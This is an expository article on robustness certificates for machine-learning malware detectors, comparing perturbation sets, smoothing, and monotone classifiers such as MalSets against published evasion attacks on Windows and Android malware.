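# Choosing perturbation sets for provably robust malware detection

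## What a robustness certificate for a malware detector promises

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal credentials or encrypt a disk for ransom. Antivirus products have long searched files for signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known programs. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) argue for machine learning because signatures usually miss new malware, even when it does the same thing as old malware, and analysts find millions of new samples every day. A classifier trained on labelled examples can flag a file that no rule matches.

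In an evasion attack, an attacker alters a malicious program so that it still works but a learned detector labels it benign. Many defences rest on experiments in which the defended detector withstands a list of known attacks. A smaller line of work aims to prove that no change within a stated set will turn the detector's verdict from malicious to benign. The proof is called a certificate, and the set of altered inputs it covers is the perturbation set. Researchers have certified malware detectors against four main sets: unlimited feature additions, a limited number of feature additions or removals, rewrites of one contiguous block of bytes, and a limited number of single-byte edits anywhere in the file. The designer's choice of set matters a great deal because an attacker whose changes fall outside it may still evade the detector.

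### Detectors that work from bytes and from features

Certification research has concentrated on static malware detectors, which classify a file without running it, either from its raw bytes or from features that a separate program extracts. Another way to classify a program is to run it inside a monitored virtual machine and record what it does, but this takes a lot of computing, and some malware detects the monitoring and changes its behaviour.

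Raff and colleagues' MalConv is the standard byte-based example. It replaces each byte of a Windows executable with a short learned vector, cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes, and applies 128 learned filters to every window. It keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and its last layers turn those 128 numbers into a verdict. Raff and colleagues discarded the location of each response because the contents of a Windows executable can sit in almost any order, with pointers in the header showing where everything is. The network takes at most 2 MB, according to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018); it pads shorter files and cuts longer ones. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reviews later byte-based detectors, which used deeper convolutional networks and then transformers.

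In the other approach, an extractor turns the file into a fixed list of measurements, called a feature vector, and the classifier receives only that vector. Detectors for Windows programs usually use the EMBER features, which *EMBER* (2018) introduced with a dataset of 1.1 million files. They include how often each byte value occurs, statistics on readable strings, header fields, section properties, and the libraries the program imports. In the 2018 comparison, a decision-tree model with default settings outperformed MalConv on this dataset, and *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of practical evasion attacks, still treated the EMBER features as the state of the art in traditional learned detection. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the vector from 2,381 to 2,568 entries and released vectors for more than 3.2 million files in six formats. In the new version, 88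 features record errors and warnings from parsing the file. Malware modified after compilation often parses badly, so an edit that hides one sign of malware can add parsing errors that these features record.

For Android apps the usual extractor is Drebin. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes its output as a set of strings in nine typed categories. One string might record that the app requests permission to send text messages, another that it calls a particular system function. The order of the strings does not matter, and their number varies from app to app. An early neural detector used the full vocabulary of 545,333 strings. Later ones often keep 10,000 and represent an app as a vector with a 1 for each string present and a 0 for each string absent.

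### Problem space and feature space

An attacker edits programs, while a feature-based classifier receives vectors. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes evasion using this distinction. The problem space contains actual programs or documents, and the feature space contains the vectors or sets that the extractor produces from them. A feature mapping φ turns each program z into its vector x = φ(z).

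The mapping from apps to feature vectors can't be reliably reversed. Two apps that differ only in strings outside a detector's vocabulary get the same vector, so nobody can recover the app from the vector. An attacker who computes a vector that the classifier would label benign still has to find a working program that produces it, and there may be none. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that this difficulty hardly arises with images, because a change to the image features translates easily into a change to the image file.

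Byte-based detectors are closer to image classifiers in this respect. MalConv's input is the file itself, up to the 2 MB limit, so a perturbation set made of byte sequences is a set of files. For detectors built on EMBER or Drebin, the perturbation set often consists of feature vectors. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026), for example, certifies its detector within a radius around a vector of 2,381 EMBER features. One edit to a program can change many of those features together, including side-effect features, which change only as a result of edits made for another purpose.

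### The definition, and how it differs from passing a test

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, state the definition for a classifier f, an input x and a neighbourhood N(x) around it. A robustness certificate is a guarantee that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

The perturbation set N(x) might contain every file within 100 byte edits of x, or every feature vector that has all the features of x and possibly others. When the set is defined by a limit on the amount of change, the certified radius is the largest limit for which the method can issue a certificate for x.

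The equation requires the same verdict across the set, but that verdict may be wrong. If a detector labels a piece of malware and all its neighbours benign, the certificate for that file is valid but useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Gimenez and colleagues define robustness more weakly, requiring only that a malicious verdict survive the attacker's changes, since an attacker gains little by getting a harmless file flagged.

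Passing a test against known attacks gives much weaker assurance than a certificate. Such a test can prove that a detector is evadable, but passing it shows only that the attacks tried, with the budgets they had, failed. Defences that relied on such tests have a poor record. Huang and colleagues recall that stronger attacks defeated six of the nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, months before it took place, and that researchers circumvented another thirteen defences soon after. Testing every possible variant is also infeasible, since by their count more than 10^308 byte sequences lie within 128 byte edits of a given file. A certificate therefore has to come from a property of the classifier that covers all of these sequences at once.

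A detector's verdict may be constant over the perturbation set for every input by construction, in which case the detector needs no per-file calculation. More often, a certifier checks one file at a time and may be inconclusive. Huang and colleagues call their certifier conservative and probabilistic. It either certifies, with high probability, that the verdict is constant over the set, or returns no certificate. A missing certificate does not mean that an evasive file exists.

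### Why the choice of the set decides what the proof is worth

A(x) is the set of files that a particular attacker can actually produce from x. To conclude that this attacker will fail, a defender must show that the verdict is constant over N(x) and that A(x) lies inside N(x), a condition called containment. A proof about the classifier can establish the first condition but not containment, which depends on the attacker's tools and what the attacker is willing to do to their own programs.

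The ideal perturbation set would be A(x) itself. Pierazzi and colleagues say that describing it requires specifying the transformations available to the attacker, the behaviour the program must keep, how plausible the result must look to a human inspector, and what preprocessing it must survive, such as the removal of dead code. The behaviour requirement cannot be checked in general, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. Pierazzi and colleagues instead use a suite of automated tests and count two programs as equivalent if both pass every test. This is workable for an attacker, who needs only one program that passes, but a defender would need a description of all the programs that pass.

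So defenders use a larger set that is easier to describe. Huang and colleagues use every byte sequence within a given number of edits. They note that this set overestimates the attacker, since many of the sequences are not valid executables and others are no longer malicious. They consider this harmless because it only makes the certificate stronger than it needs to be. They also think some overestimate is probably necessary, since functionally equivalent files "are difficult to specify, let alone analyze".

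The remark is correct, but a larger set has drawbacks. The proof has to cover files that no attacker would ever send, so the method may certify fewer inputs or need a cruder classifier to succeed. A set can also be so large that no useful detector satisfies the condition. If N(x) held every possible file, only a detector that always returned the same verdict could be certified. Even a much smaller set may include ordinary harmless programs, and a certificate for the malicious file then guarantees that the detector flags them too. This seems a minor worry for sets that allow a hundred or so byte edits to a program, since nearly all the files in them are damaged copies of that program.

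Making the perturbation set too narrow is worse than making it too broad. If a detector has a valid certificate for 128 byte edits and an attacker appends two million bytes, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the new file, so the defender could check the proof and find nothing wrong. A narrow set can still be a reasonable choice when its designers state it openly. Herzog and colleagues define their attacker as one who only adds content to an Android app, and they note that removing or obfuscating content is feasible but out of scope. Readers can then consider whether the attackers they care about only add content.

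### Small distances suit images better than programs

Most methods for certifying classifiers were developed for images, where the usual perturbation set is a small ball, meaning every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most some amount ε. Gimenez and colleagues illustrate why this suits images with a fraudulent email that carries a bank's logo. The sender needs the spam filter to miss the logo but the human reader to recognise it, so the change must be small. A malware victim never looks at the bytes, so the attacker can add a megabyte of irrelevant data without losing anything, as long as the program still runs and does its work. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe the attacker by a set of available transformations, each of which the attacker may apply as often as desired.

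Measuring the distance between files is also awkward. In an image, brightness 116 looks much like brightness 117. Raff and colleagues argued that nearby byte values are not similar in this way, because a byte's meaning depends on context. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for instance, byte 116 can stand for "jump if equal" and byte 117 for "jump if not equal". Comparing files position by position is a poor measure too. Inserting one byte at the front of a file shifts every later byte by one place, so the original and modified files disagree almost wherever neighbouring bytes differ.

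The Levenshtein distance fixes this last problem. It is the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, so the file with one extra byte is at distance 1 from the original. But the distance can still be large when code is rearranged. Raff and colleagues observe that a program's functions can change places as long as the addresses that refer to them are corrected. Moving one 10,000-byte function can take up to 20,000 edits, half to delete it and half to insert it elsewhere, while the program behaves exactly as before.

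Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort. Many published attacks repeatedly make small local edits and check the detector's verdict as they go, so the distance grows roughly in step with the number of rounds, and the attacker has a reason to keep it low. This is a fair argument for such attacks, but it doesn't apply to an attack that adds megabytes in one step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which edit millions of bytes arguably fall outside their model, and they present the edit-distance set as a step towards realistic perturbation sets.

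### Smoothing: certifying by vote

Proving properties of a large neural network directly is hard. Smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and proving the guarantee for a voting procedure built around it. The procedure makes many randomly altered or partial copies of the input, for instance by deleting bytes at random. The network, called the base classifier, labels each copy malicious or benign, and the smoothed detector returns the label that wins the vote.

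The guarantee comes from the random alteration. If two files differ in only a few bytes, randomly deleting most of the bytes in each will often remove the differences, leaving a copy that could have come from either file. The two files therefore produce nearly the same mixture of altered copies, which limits how much their shares of malicious votes can differ, however the base classifier labels any single copy. If the winning margin for the original file exceeds that limit, every file within the stated distance receives the same label. The limit depends on the kind of alteration and the kind of change to the file, so it varies between smoothing methods.

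Computing the exact vote share is usually infeasible because there are too many possible altered copies. The detector instead samples some copies and computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with a stated probability. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to pick the label and a separate 4,000 to bound its share at 95% confidence, following a procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described for images in 2019. If all 4,000 votes agree, an exact binomial calculation puts the true share above 99.9%. Giri and colleagues draw only 50 votes, and if all 50 agreed, the bound would be about 94%. When the bound falls below the threshold for a win, Huang and colleagues' procedure abstains, and the file gets neither a label nor a certificate.

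The 95% confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so among a thousand certified files, as many as fifty, on average, could rest on an unlucky sample. A stricter confidence level and more votes reduce that number with modest extra computation. A method that uses few enough partial copies to label them all can count every vote and needs no confidence bound. The harder problem is that the base classifier has to work on damaged inputs. A network trained only on whole files generally does badly on fragments, so designers train it on altered copies from the start.

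### An example file and five attacks

A malicious Windows program of 250,000 bytes is a convenient test case for the different perturbation sets. The size is realistic because a median certified radius of 137 bytes was 0.0555% of file size in one experiment by Huang and colleagues, which implies a typical file of roughly 247,000 bytes.

We can compare it with five published attacks that Huang and colleagues ran on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2, a dataset they compiled from public sources. For each attack, they report the median Levenshtein distance between the original file and the altered one. The last column compares that distance with the size of the 250,000-byte file.

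| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance | Relative to 250,000 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HField | Header fields that do not affect how the program runs, such as section names and the checksum | 17 bytes | 0.007% |
| HDOS | Parts of the old DOS header that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0.02% |
| Disp | Pieces of program code, which move to a new section and leave instructions with no effect in their place | 17.2 KB | about 7% |
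| Slack | Unused bytes in gaps inside the file or after its end | 34.7 KB | about 14% |
| GAMMA | The end of the file, which gains sections from harmless programs, with matching changes to the header | 2.10 MB | more than eight times the file |

All five attacks aim to leave the program working, but their distances range from 17 bytes to about two million. A set that allows 100 edits anywhere in the file contains the median HField and HDOS results, but the medians for the other three are more than 170 times that limit. The attacks also differ in where they change bytes. HField and HDOS stay within the headers. Disp changes the code in several places and adds a section. GAMMA puts nearly all its changes at the end of the file but must also alter the header near the front, so even its changes are not confined to one stretch.

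The figures are medians, so half of the altered files lie further from their originals. Huang and colleagues also placed no limit on the number of edits in these attacks. An attacker trying to change as few bytes as possible might evade a detector with fewer, so the table gives no lower limit on what evasion requires.

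## Certifying against attackers who can only add features

Suppose an attacker can put anything into a malicious program but can take nothing out. For detectors that classify a set of strings, such as the Drebin strings of an Android app, Herzog and colleagues write this condition as

E(z) ⊆ E(T(z)),

where z is the program, T is the attacker's change and E is the extractor. Every string that the extractor found in the original is still there afterwards. For a numeric feature vector the condition becomes x ≤ x′, which means that no entry of the altered vector x′ is smaller than the matching entry of x. The perturbation set of x is then every vector at or above x, however far above. An attacker who adds ten imports is inside it, and so is one who adds ten thousand.

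### A proof that covers every file at once

A one-line proof certifies a monotone detector against this set. The detector's malware score f never falls when a feature is added or increased, so x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Suppose the detector flags every file whose score is at least a threshold τ. If it flags x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, so it also flags the altered file x′.

The argument holds for every file, including malware that nobody has written yet, so there is no need to compute a radius, sample votes or state a confidence level. The guarantee covers only malicious verdicts, which is all that Gimenez and colleagues ask for.

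In an example with invented weights, a linear detector adds up a weight for each library that a Windows program imports and flags the program if the total reaches 2. The networking library ws2_32.dll has weight 2, and advapi32.dll, which gives access to the registry, has 1.5. Two user interface libraries count as signs of harmless software, so comdlg32.dll has weight −1 and uxtheme.dll has −1.5. Malware that imports ws2_32.dll and advapi32.dll scores 3.5 and is flagged. If its author also imports the two interface libraries, without using them, the score drops to 1 and the file passes.

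If the designer now forbids negative weights, the interface libraries count for 0. The malware scores 3.5 with or without them, and no further import can reduce that. But a harmless remote-support tool that imports all four libraries also scores 3.5, up from 1, because the interface libraries no longer lower its score. The designer can raise the threshold and miss some malware, or keep it and flag the tool. No monotone model on these four features can flag the malware and clear the tool, because the tool has every feature that the malware has.

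### From feature vectors to programs

The one-line proof applies to vectors, but attackers edit programs. Gimenez and colleagues connect the two with an ordering on programs. They take a set M of transformations available to the attacker and write P ≤_M P′ if the attacker can turn P into P′ using transformations from M. This relation is a preorder because every program is related to itself and transformations can be chained. Many pairs of programs are unrelated, and some are related in both directions, for example when the attacker can rename a section of the file and rename it back.

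Their Definition 1 calls a classifier f with feature mapping φ and threshold τ robust if, for all programs P and P′ with P ≤_M P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Proposition 1 shows that a detector is robust if its feature mapping is monotone, so that P ≤_M P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and its classifier is monotone too. The proof chains the two implications. A designer can build the classifier's monotonicity into the model. The mapping's monotonicity is the containment condition again, and it must be justified feature by feature for a particular attacker. If the attacker can both raise and lower a feature, a monotone mapping has to give it the same value throughout, so in practice the designer must drop the feature.

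Many standard features fail in a less obvious way, and Gimenez and colleagues give the byte histogram as their example. The EMBER features include a histogram of the bytes in a file's readable strings. A program might have 1,000 characters of readable text, of which 80, or 8%, are slashes from web addresses. If the attacker adds 3,000 characters with no slashes, the share falls to 2%, although every original string is still in the file. A monotone classifier that treats slashes as suspicious will then give a lower score. The guarantee fails even though the attacker only added content and the classifier is monotone, because the extractor records each character's share of the text, which added content can lower.

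Appending bytes can lower any proportion or average, but it can't lower a plain count, such as the number of slashes. Presumably this is why Gimenez and colleagues include a section's total entropy, which is its average entropy per byte multiplied by its length, among their features. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and it is high in encrypted content. Appending zeros lowers the average, but appending bytes can't lower the total.

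They picked 40 features by hand on these principles, assuming an attacker who lacks the malware's source code. Some features record signs of tampering, such as a removed signature. Others are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections or of statically imported functions. They trained detectors on these features and on EMBER, using 12,000 malicious files from 120 families and 12,000 harmless ones, and tested on 550 other malware families. To test robustness, they ran eight published attacks on each of 200 malicious files that the detector had flagged, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table gives the share of these files that the detector still flagged under all eight attacks. Gimenez and colleagues define their robustness column as the share evaded, but they treat 100% as the best result in their discussion. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores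 above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Not evaded, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Not evaded, EMBER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone models did slightly worse under attack than the unconstrained ones. Monotonicity did not help there because feature values could decrease. With the 40 features, Proposition 1 applies and no attack succeeded, but the AUC of the monotone models fell sharply, to 69.0% and 76.2%.

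The ordinary neural network also survived every attack on the 40 features, with an AUC of 89.9%. That result comes from testing eight attacks with a one-minute time limit, whereas a theorem guarantees the monotone models' robustness. A defender reading this table could reasonably wonder whether the theorem is worth losing 20 points of AUC. Gimenez and colleagues think the best trade-off is an unconstrained random forest on the 40 features, which has no certificate but reaches 94.6% AUC, with 98.5% of files failing to evade it.

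### How much the converse gives

Proposition 2 runs the other way: every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one on different features. Formally, if f is robust, there are functions g and h such that

f∘φ = (f∘h)∘(g∘φ)

and f∘h is monotone. The proof ranks all feature vectors by the score that f gives them. The function g sends each vector to its place in the ranking, and h picks one representative vector for each place. Scoring the representative gives the same result as scoring the original, and a higher place never has a lower score.

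This result is weaker than it looks, because g can be the score itself, and the "monotone detector" f∘h then just copies its input to its output. Any classifier can be rewritten this way, robust or not. Robustness matters only for the further claim that the new features g∘φ cannot fall when the attacker changes the program, and the proof of that claim uses slightly more than Definition 1 supplies. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a detector still satisfies the definition if an attack lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. The proof works if the yes-or-no verdict replaces the score, but it then shows only that a robust detector's verdict is a feature the attacker cannot lower, which is close to restating the definition.

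Herzog and colleagues cite the result to support the claim that monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient for robustness against additions. A robust classifier's verdict must be monotone, but its score need not be. This matters in practice because a monotone score keeps its certificate at any threshold the operator later chooses, whereas a robust verdict is certified only at τ.

The proposition shows that if an accurate detector that withstands a given attacker exists, then an accurate monotone detector also exists on some set of features. The accuracy lost in the table above is therefore specific to those features and models, and better features might recover it. The proof doesn't show how to find better features, but ERDALT, a method that Gimenez and colleagues built on it, tries to learn them from examples of attacks.

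### Choosing features by the direction they can move

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, had already built such a detector and measured the loss in detection performance on a large scale. They started with about 200,000 yes-or-no features that earlier researchers had extracted from reports by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. VirusTotal also runs each file in a sandbox, so some features record behaviour and the detector is not purely static.

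For each category of features, they considered which way an attacker could easily change it. They kept features that can easily change only from no to yes, and reversed those that can easily change only from yes to no. For example, a trusted signature is easy to strip but hard to obtain, so the reversed feature records that a program lacks one. They dropped features that can easily change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. This left 8 of 13 categories and about 100,000 features.

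Several features had to be rebuilt first:

- An attacker can easily swap a static import, listed in the file, for a dynamic one, loaded while the program runs. Incer and colleagues merged the two into a single feature per library, which the swap leaves unchanged.
- Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. Separate features for each packer would let an attacker turn one off by switching to another, so a single feature records whether any packer was detected.
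- Counts of file operations became a series of yes-or-no features, one for each power of two, such as "opened at least 32 files".

The classifier was XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many small decision trees. Its monotone option ensures at each split that the branch for the larger feature value never predicts a lower score than the other branch, and applies the resulting bounds on scores to the splits below.

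The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. Incer and colleagues counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus vendors did. They chose five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false positives, while an unconstrained classifier using all the features detected 74.6% with 0.9% false positives. Incer and colleagues call this gap of roughly 13 points the cost of security. The comparison does not separate the effects of two restrictions on the monotone classifier, which had only half the features and could not use evidence that a program was benign.

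Running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one does closes most of the gap. Any file the monotone classifier flags stays flagged, however many features the attacker adds. In tests on the same five dates, this combination detected 75% of malware on average at about 1% false positives, and the monotone classifier alone accounted for 56%. So the defender gets the ordinary classifier's detection rate and a certificate for about three quarters of the detections. The rest remain as easy to evade as before. This seems to me much better than replacing the ordinary classifier.

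Citing Incer and colleagues' work, Microsoft adopted the same arrangement in late 2018, adding monotone logistic regression models to its Defender antivirus alongside the ordinary models. It reports that the monotone models catch less malware overall, but that one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches.

Microsoft also reports that attackers have impersonated registered businesses to obtain valid signing certificates, and that the ransomware LockerGoga carried one. Incer and colleagues' signature feature is partly protected, because they trust only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data, and a newly obtained certificate would not qualify. A key stolen from a trusted signer would still break their assumption. Microsoft's monotone models avoid the problem by ignoring signatures.

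### Neural networks with non-negative weights

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) applies the non-negative weight restriction to networks that use yes-or-no features, then loosens it to recover accuracy, so the proof no longer holds. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman et al., 2018) applies the restriction to the byte-based network MalConv and other models.

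The guarantee fails for MalConv. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers evaded the non-negative version by appending content, and traces the failure to the embedding layer, which turns bytes into vectors. Non-negative weights make the score rise with the numbers in those vectors, but appending bytes does not necessarily raise any of them, so the score is not necessarily monotone in the attacker's actions. Padding is one likely cause, since bytes appended to a short file replace padding and may have vectors with lower numbers.

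The idea works better when the input grows over time. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to logs of a running program, where each new line can only raise the predicted probability of malware. This also suits live monitoring, because later lines can't reverse a malicious verdict.

### MalSets: taking the maximum instead of the sum

In MalSets (2026), Herzog and colleagues try to reduce the drawbacks of monotone detection on Android. They first explain why adding features works so well against ordinary neural detectors. The first layer of such a network assigns each string a column of weights and adds up the columns of the strings present in an app. Each entry of the sum, called a channel, feeds the rest of the network.

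Suppose two strings in a malicious app contribute 2 and 1 to a channel that indicates malware, giving it a value of 3. Adding five strings that contribute −1 each lowers the value to −2, which the activation function turns into 0. The suspicious strings are still in the app, but the channel no longer gives any evidence of malware. Even without negative contributions, many small positive ones can add up in channels that indicate harmless software.

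MalSets takes the largest contribution in each channel instead of the sum. In the example, the channel stands at 2 before the attack and at 2 after it. In general, if o is the set of added strings and r(S) the vector of 200 channel maxima for an app with strings S, then

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S).

This alone doesn't stop the attacker, who can still raise channels that count as benign evidence. MalSets therefore feeds the channels into a monotone head, a final linear layer with non-negative weights, so the score can never fall when strings are added. The network that computes each string's contributions needs no constraint, because it handles every string separately and additions don't change the existing contributions. MalSets also replaces the fixed vocabulary with a general-purpose text encoder, which turns any string into numbers, including strings that first appear after training.

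The test used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on 2021, updated it every month with labels for the 400 apps with the least certain predictions, and reported results for the last 30 months. The five attackers ranged from one that added random material to one that knew the model fully. Each could add up to 100 pieces of code harvested from benign apps. The experiment added the strings recorded for each piece to the app's feature set. Evasion rates count only malware that the detector flagged before the attack.

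The table shows the F1 scores of matching pairs of detectors without any attack. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column gives the fully informed attacker's evasion rate against the unconstrained version. The rate was 0% against every monotone version.

| Detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Evasion, unconstrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
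| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| Maximum per channel, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 | 97.1% |
| Maximum per channel, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

The theorem guarantees the zeros, so the informative numbers are the F1 scores. MalSets scores 14.5 points higher than the boosted trees, which are adapted from Incer and colleagues' method, and slightly higher than the ordinary neural network. Its F1 is a fifth lower than that of its own unconstrained version. An F1 of 38.4 is low in absolute terms, and the certificate doesn't help with malware that the detector misses even before an attacker modifies it.

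MalSets' advantage under attack is smaller once the defender retrains. In a further test, the informed attacker altered every malicious app, and the monthly updates included the altered apps. When the attacker stopped as soon as the verdict flipped, the unconstrained version of MalSets recovered to an F1 of 36.7. MalSets scored 38.4, a difference within the variation between training runs. When the attacker kept altering each app until it also looked safe enough to escape manual labelling, the unconstrained version fell to 30.3, and the best unconstrained rival reached 34.1.

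Much of MalSets' gain seems to come from using more strings. Monotone detectors do poorly when a harmless app contains everything that a malicious one does, like the remote-support tool in the import example. Herzog and colleagues report that this overlap affects 32% of malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with no fixed vocabulary. The text encoder may matter less, since a monotone maximum-per-channel model with 100,000 strings and no encoder reached an F1 of 40.5, slightly above MalSets. Its confidence scores were less reliable, however.

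### Changes that make a feature fall

Herzog and colleagues leave out removal, obfuscation, and poisoning (tampering with the training data), and their results come from a single dataset. Any change that lowers a feature matters for the certificate, and attackers can make such changes in several ways.

Substitution replaces one function call or library with an equivalent, which raises one feature and lowers another. Neither feature vector is then at or above the other in every coordinate, so the theorem doesn't apply. Incer and colleagues' merged import feature handles one such swap, but designers can only merge features for swaps they have thought of. Obfuscation has a similar effect on many features at once. Renaming an app's components or encrypting its text removes many extracted strings and adds new ones, while the app behaves as before.

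Packing is harder to classify. Incer and colleagues treat it as an addition, since the packer feature goes from no to yes, and they argue that malware authors who already use a packer have reasons to keep it. This works for their detector largely because the sandbox still records the libraries that a packed program loads when it runs. A purely static extractor finds mostly the wrapper, so packing a previously unpacked program can add one feature and remove hundreds.

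When an attacker simply removes a feature, a monotone detector's score can only fall or stay the same, so monotonicity alone doesn't protect against removal. Herzog and colleagues write that it protects MalSets when the removed features are benign. Their claim is right for strings that don't set the maximum in any channel, but a harmless-looking string may well set one. They call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem.

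## Why removing features from working malware is thought harder

The certificates for monotone detectors cover any number of added features but no removed ones. Their practical value therefore depends on how hard it is to remove a feature from malware without breaking it. Many researchers think this is much harder than adding a feature, and their argument starts from what a program can contain and still work.

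A program can contain material that it never uses. An Android app lists the permissions it wants in its manifest, a file that describes the app to the operating system, and adding an entry there doesn't change what the app does. Neither does adding code that the app never runs. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) adds both to malicious apps. A static extractor records the new permissions and function calls because it cannot detect that the app never uses them.

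Removing a feature is riskier than adding one because the malware may depend on it. Suppose an app steals money by sending text messages to a premium-rate number. It needs the permission to send messages and the system call that sends them. An attacker who deletes either one gets a file that looks more harmless but no longer steals anything. The app may work without some of its other features, but the attacker has to find out which by understanding the code or testing each altered version.

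Gimenez and colleagues also argue that removing features can take more effort than adding them. Off-the-shelf tools can automatically add sections to a compiled Windows program, whereas removing a static import requires the source code, which not every attacker has. In malware-as-a-service, developers sell or rent finished malware to customers who carry out the attacks, and these customers may have only the compiled program.

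Researchers have relied on this asymmetry in different ways. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an Android attack by Grosse, Papernot and colleagues that only adds features, and only ones that don't interfere with those already present. Grosse and colleagues did not build the altered apps, but Tong and colleagues treat the attack as realistic because of this restriction, assuming without a test that the additions are harmless. Incer and colleagues instead judge the asymmetry category by category, and Gimenez and colleagues claim it only for an attacker without the source code.

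Additions have also worked well enough that attackers rarely needed anything else. Herzog and colleagues trace the method to spam. More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that a few words typical of legitimate email could get a spam message past a filter. Šrndić and Laskov later inserted content into malicious PDF files and lowered their scores on the PDFRate detector from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. An attacker who can do that has little reason to try removing content, so the predominance of add-only attacks in published work is weak evidence that removal is hard. Tong and colleagues model evasion as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. If the defender deploys a monotone detector, additions stop working and attackers have a new reason to try removal.

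### Additions can break a program too

Scano and colleagues dispute that adding content is as safe as the argument assumes. Several Android attacks transplant code by copying a piece of a harmless app, with everything it depends on, into the malicious one. The transplanted code never runs, so in theory it can't break the app. Scano and colleagues report that in practice the altered app often fails to build or is malformed, because each piece brings along a lot of unrelated code.

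Scano and colleagues rate how often published attacks leave the malware working. Two of the four transplantation attacks get a low rating and two a medium one, including EvadeDroid, which Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, presents as a practical attack on detectors whose internals the attacker doesn't know. ADE, which makes small additions and also obfuscates, gets a low rating because its implementation has faults, such as leaving references to components that it has changed. DroidBreaker also adds and obfuscates in small steps, but gets a high rating. The ratings are rough, and DroidBreaker is Scano and colleagues' own tool, but they suggest that careful engineering matters at least as much as whether a change adds or removes something.

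The ratings also depend on what counts as working. Most earlier researchers checked only that an altered app could be rebuilt, installed and perhaps launched. Scano and colleagues argue that such checks overstate success, because malicious code often runs in the background with nothing on screen. They run the original and the altered app on a physical phone, take both through the same sequence of screens, and record calls to system functions that matter for security, such as those for storage and networking. An altered app passes if it logs no fatal error, never runs the injected code, and still makes the calls that the original made. This test is much stricter, but it can only find differences in behaviour that the run triggers.

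Adding features can break malware, so the gap in difficulty between adding and removing features is smaller than it would be if additions never broke it. The addition-only certificate still holds when an addition breaks the malware, because its perturbation set only includes an extra file that nobody would send.

### Features that disappear while the behaviour stays

A static feature is a trace of some behaviour in the file, and an attacker may be able to erase the trace while keeping the behaviour. DroidBreaker does this to Android apps by renaming components, encrypting web addresses, and calling system functions indirectly so that the direct calls no longer appear in the code. It works on the compiled app, so the attacker doesn't need the source. An attacker can automate the removal of at least these features, much as they would automate addition.

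Scano and colleagues report that DroidBreaker, which combines additions with obfuscation, cuts detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal by roughly half. The combination can therefore work against deployed products as well as research models, but it is unclear from this figure how much of the drop came from hiding features.

Hiding one feature can introduce others. Scano and colleagues give the example of a linear detector with three features, where obfuscating the feature that looks most worth hiding adds another suspicious feature whose weight cancels the gain. A monotone detector makes this problem worse for the attacker, since an added feature can never lower its score. But for Drebin features, Scano and colleagues can predict most side effects by matching strings, and their attack then picks changes that still help the attacker.

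Packing hides far more at once. A packer hides the contents of a finished program and adds a small routine that restores them in memory at start-up. It doesn't need the source code, so the customer of a malware service can use one. Packing would usually lower the number of statically imported functions, one of the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues selected. They mention that packing can hide content, but claim monotonicity for their features only against an attacker with "no particular capability".

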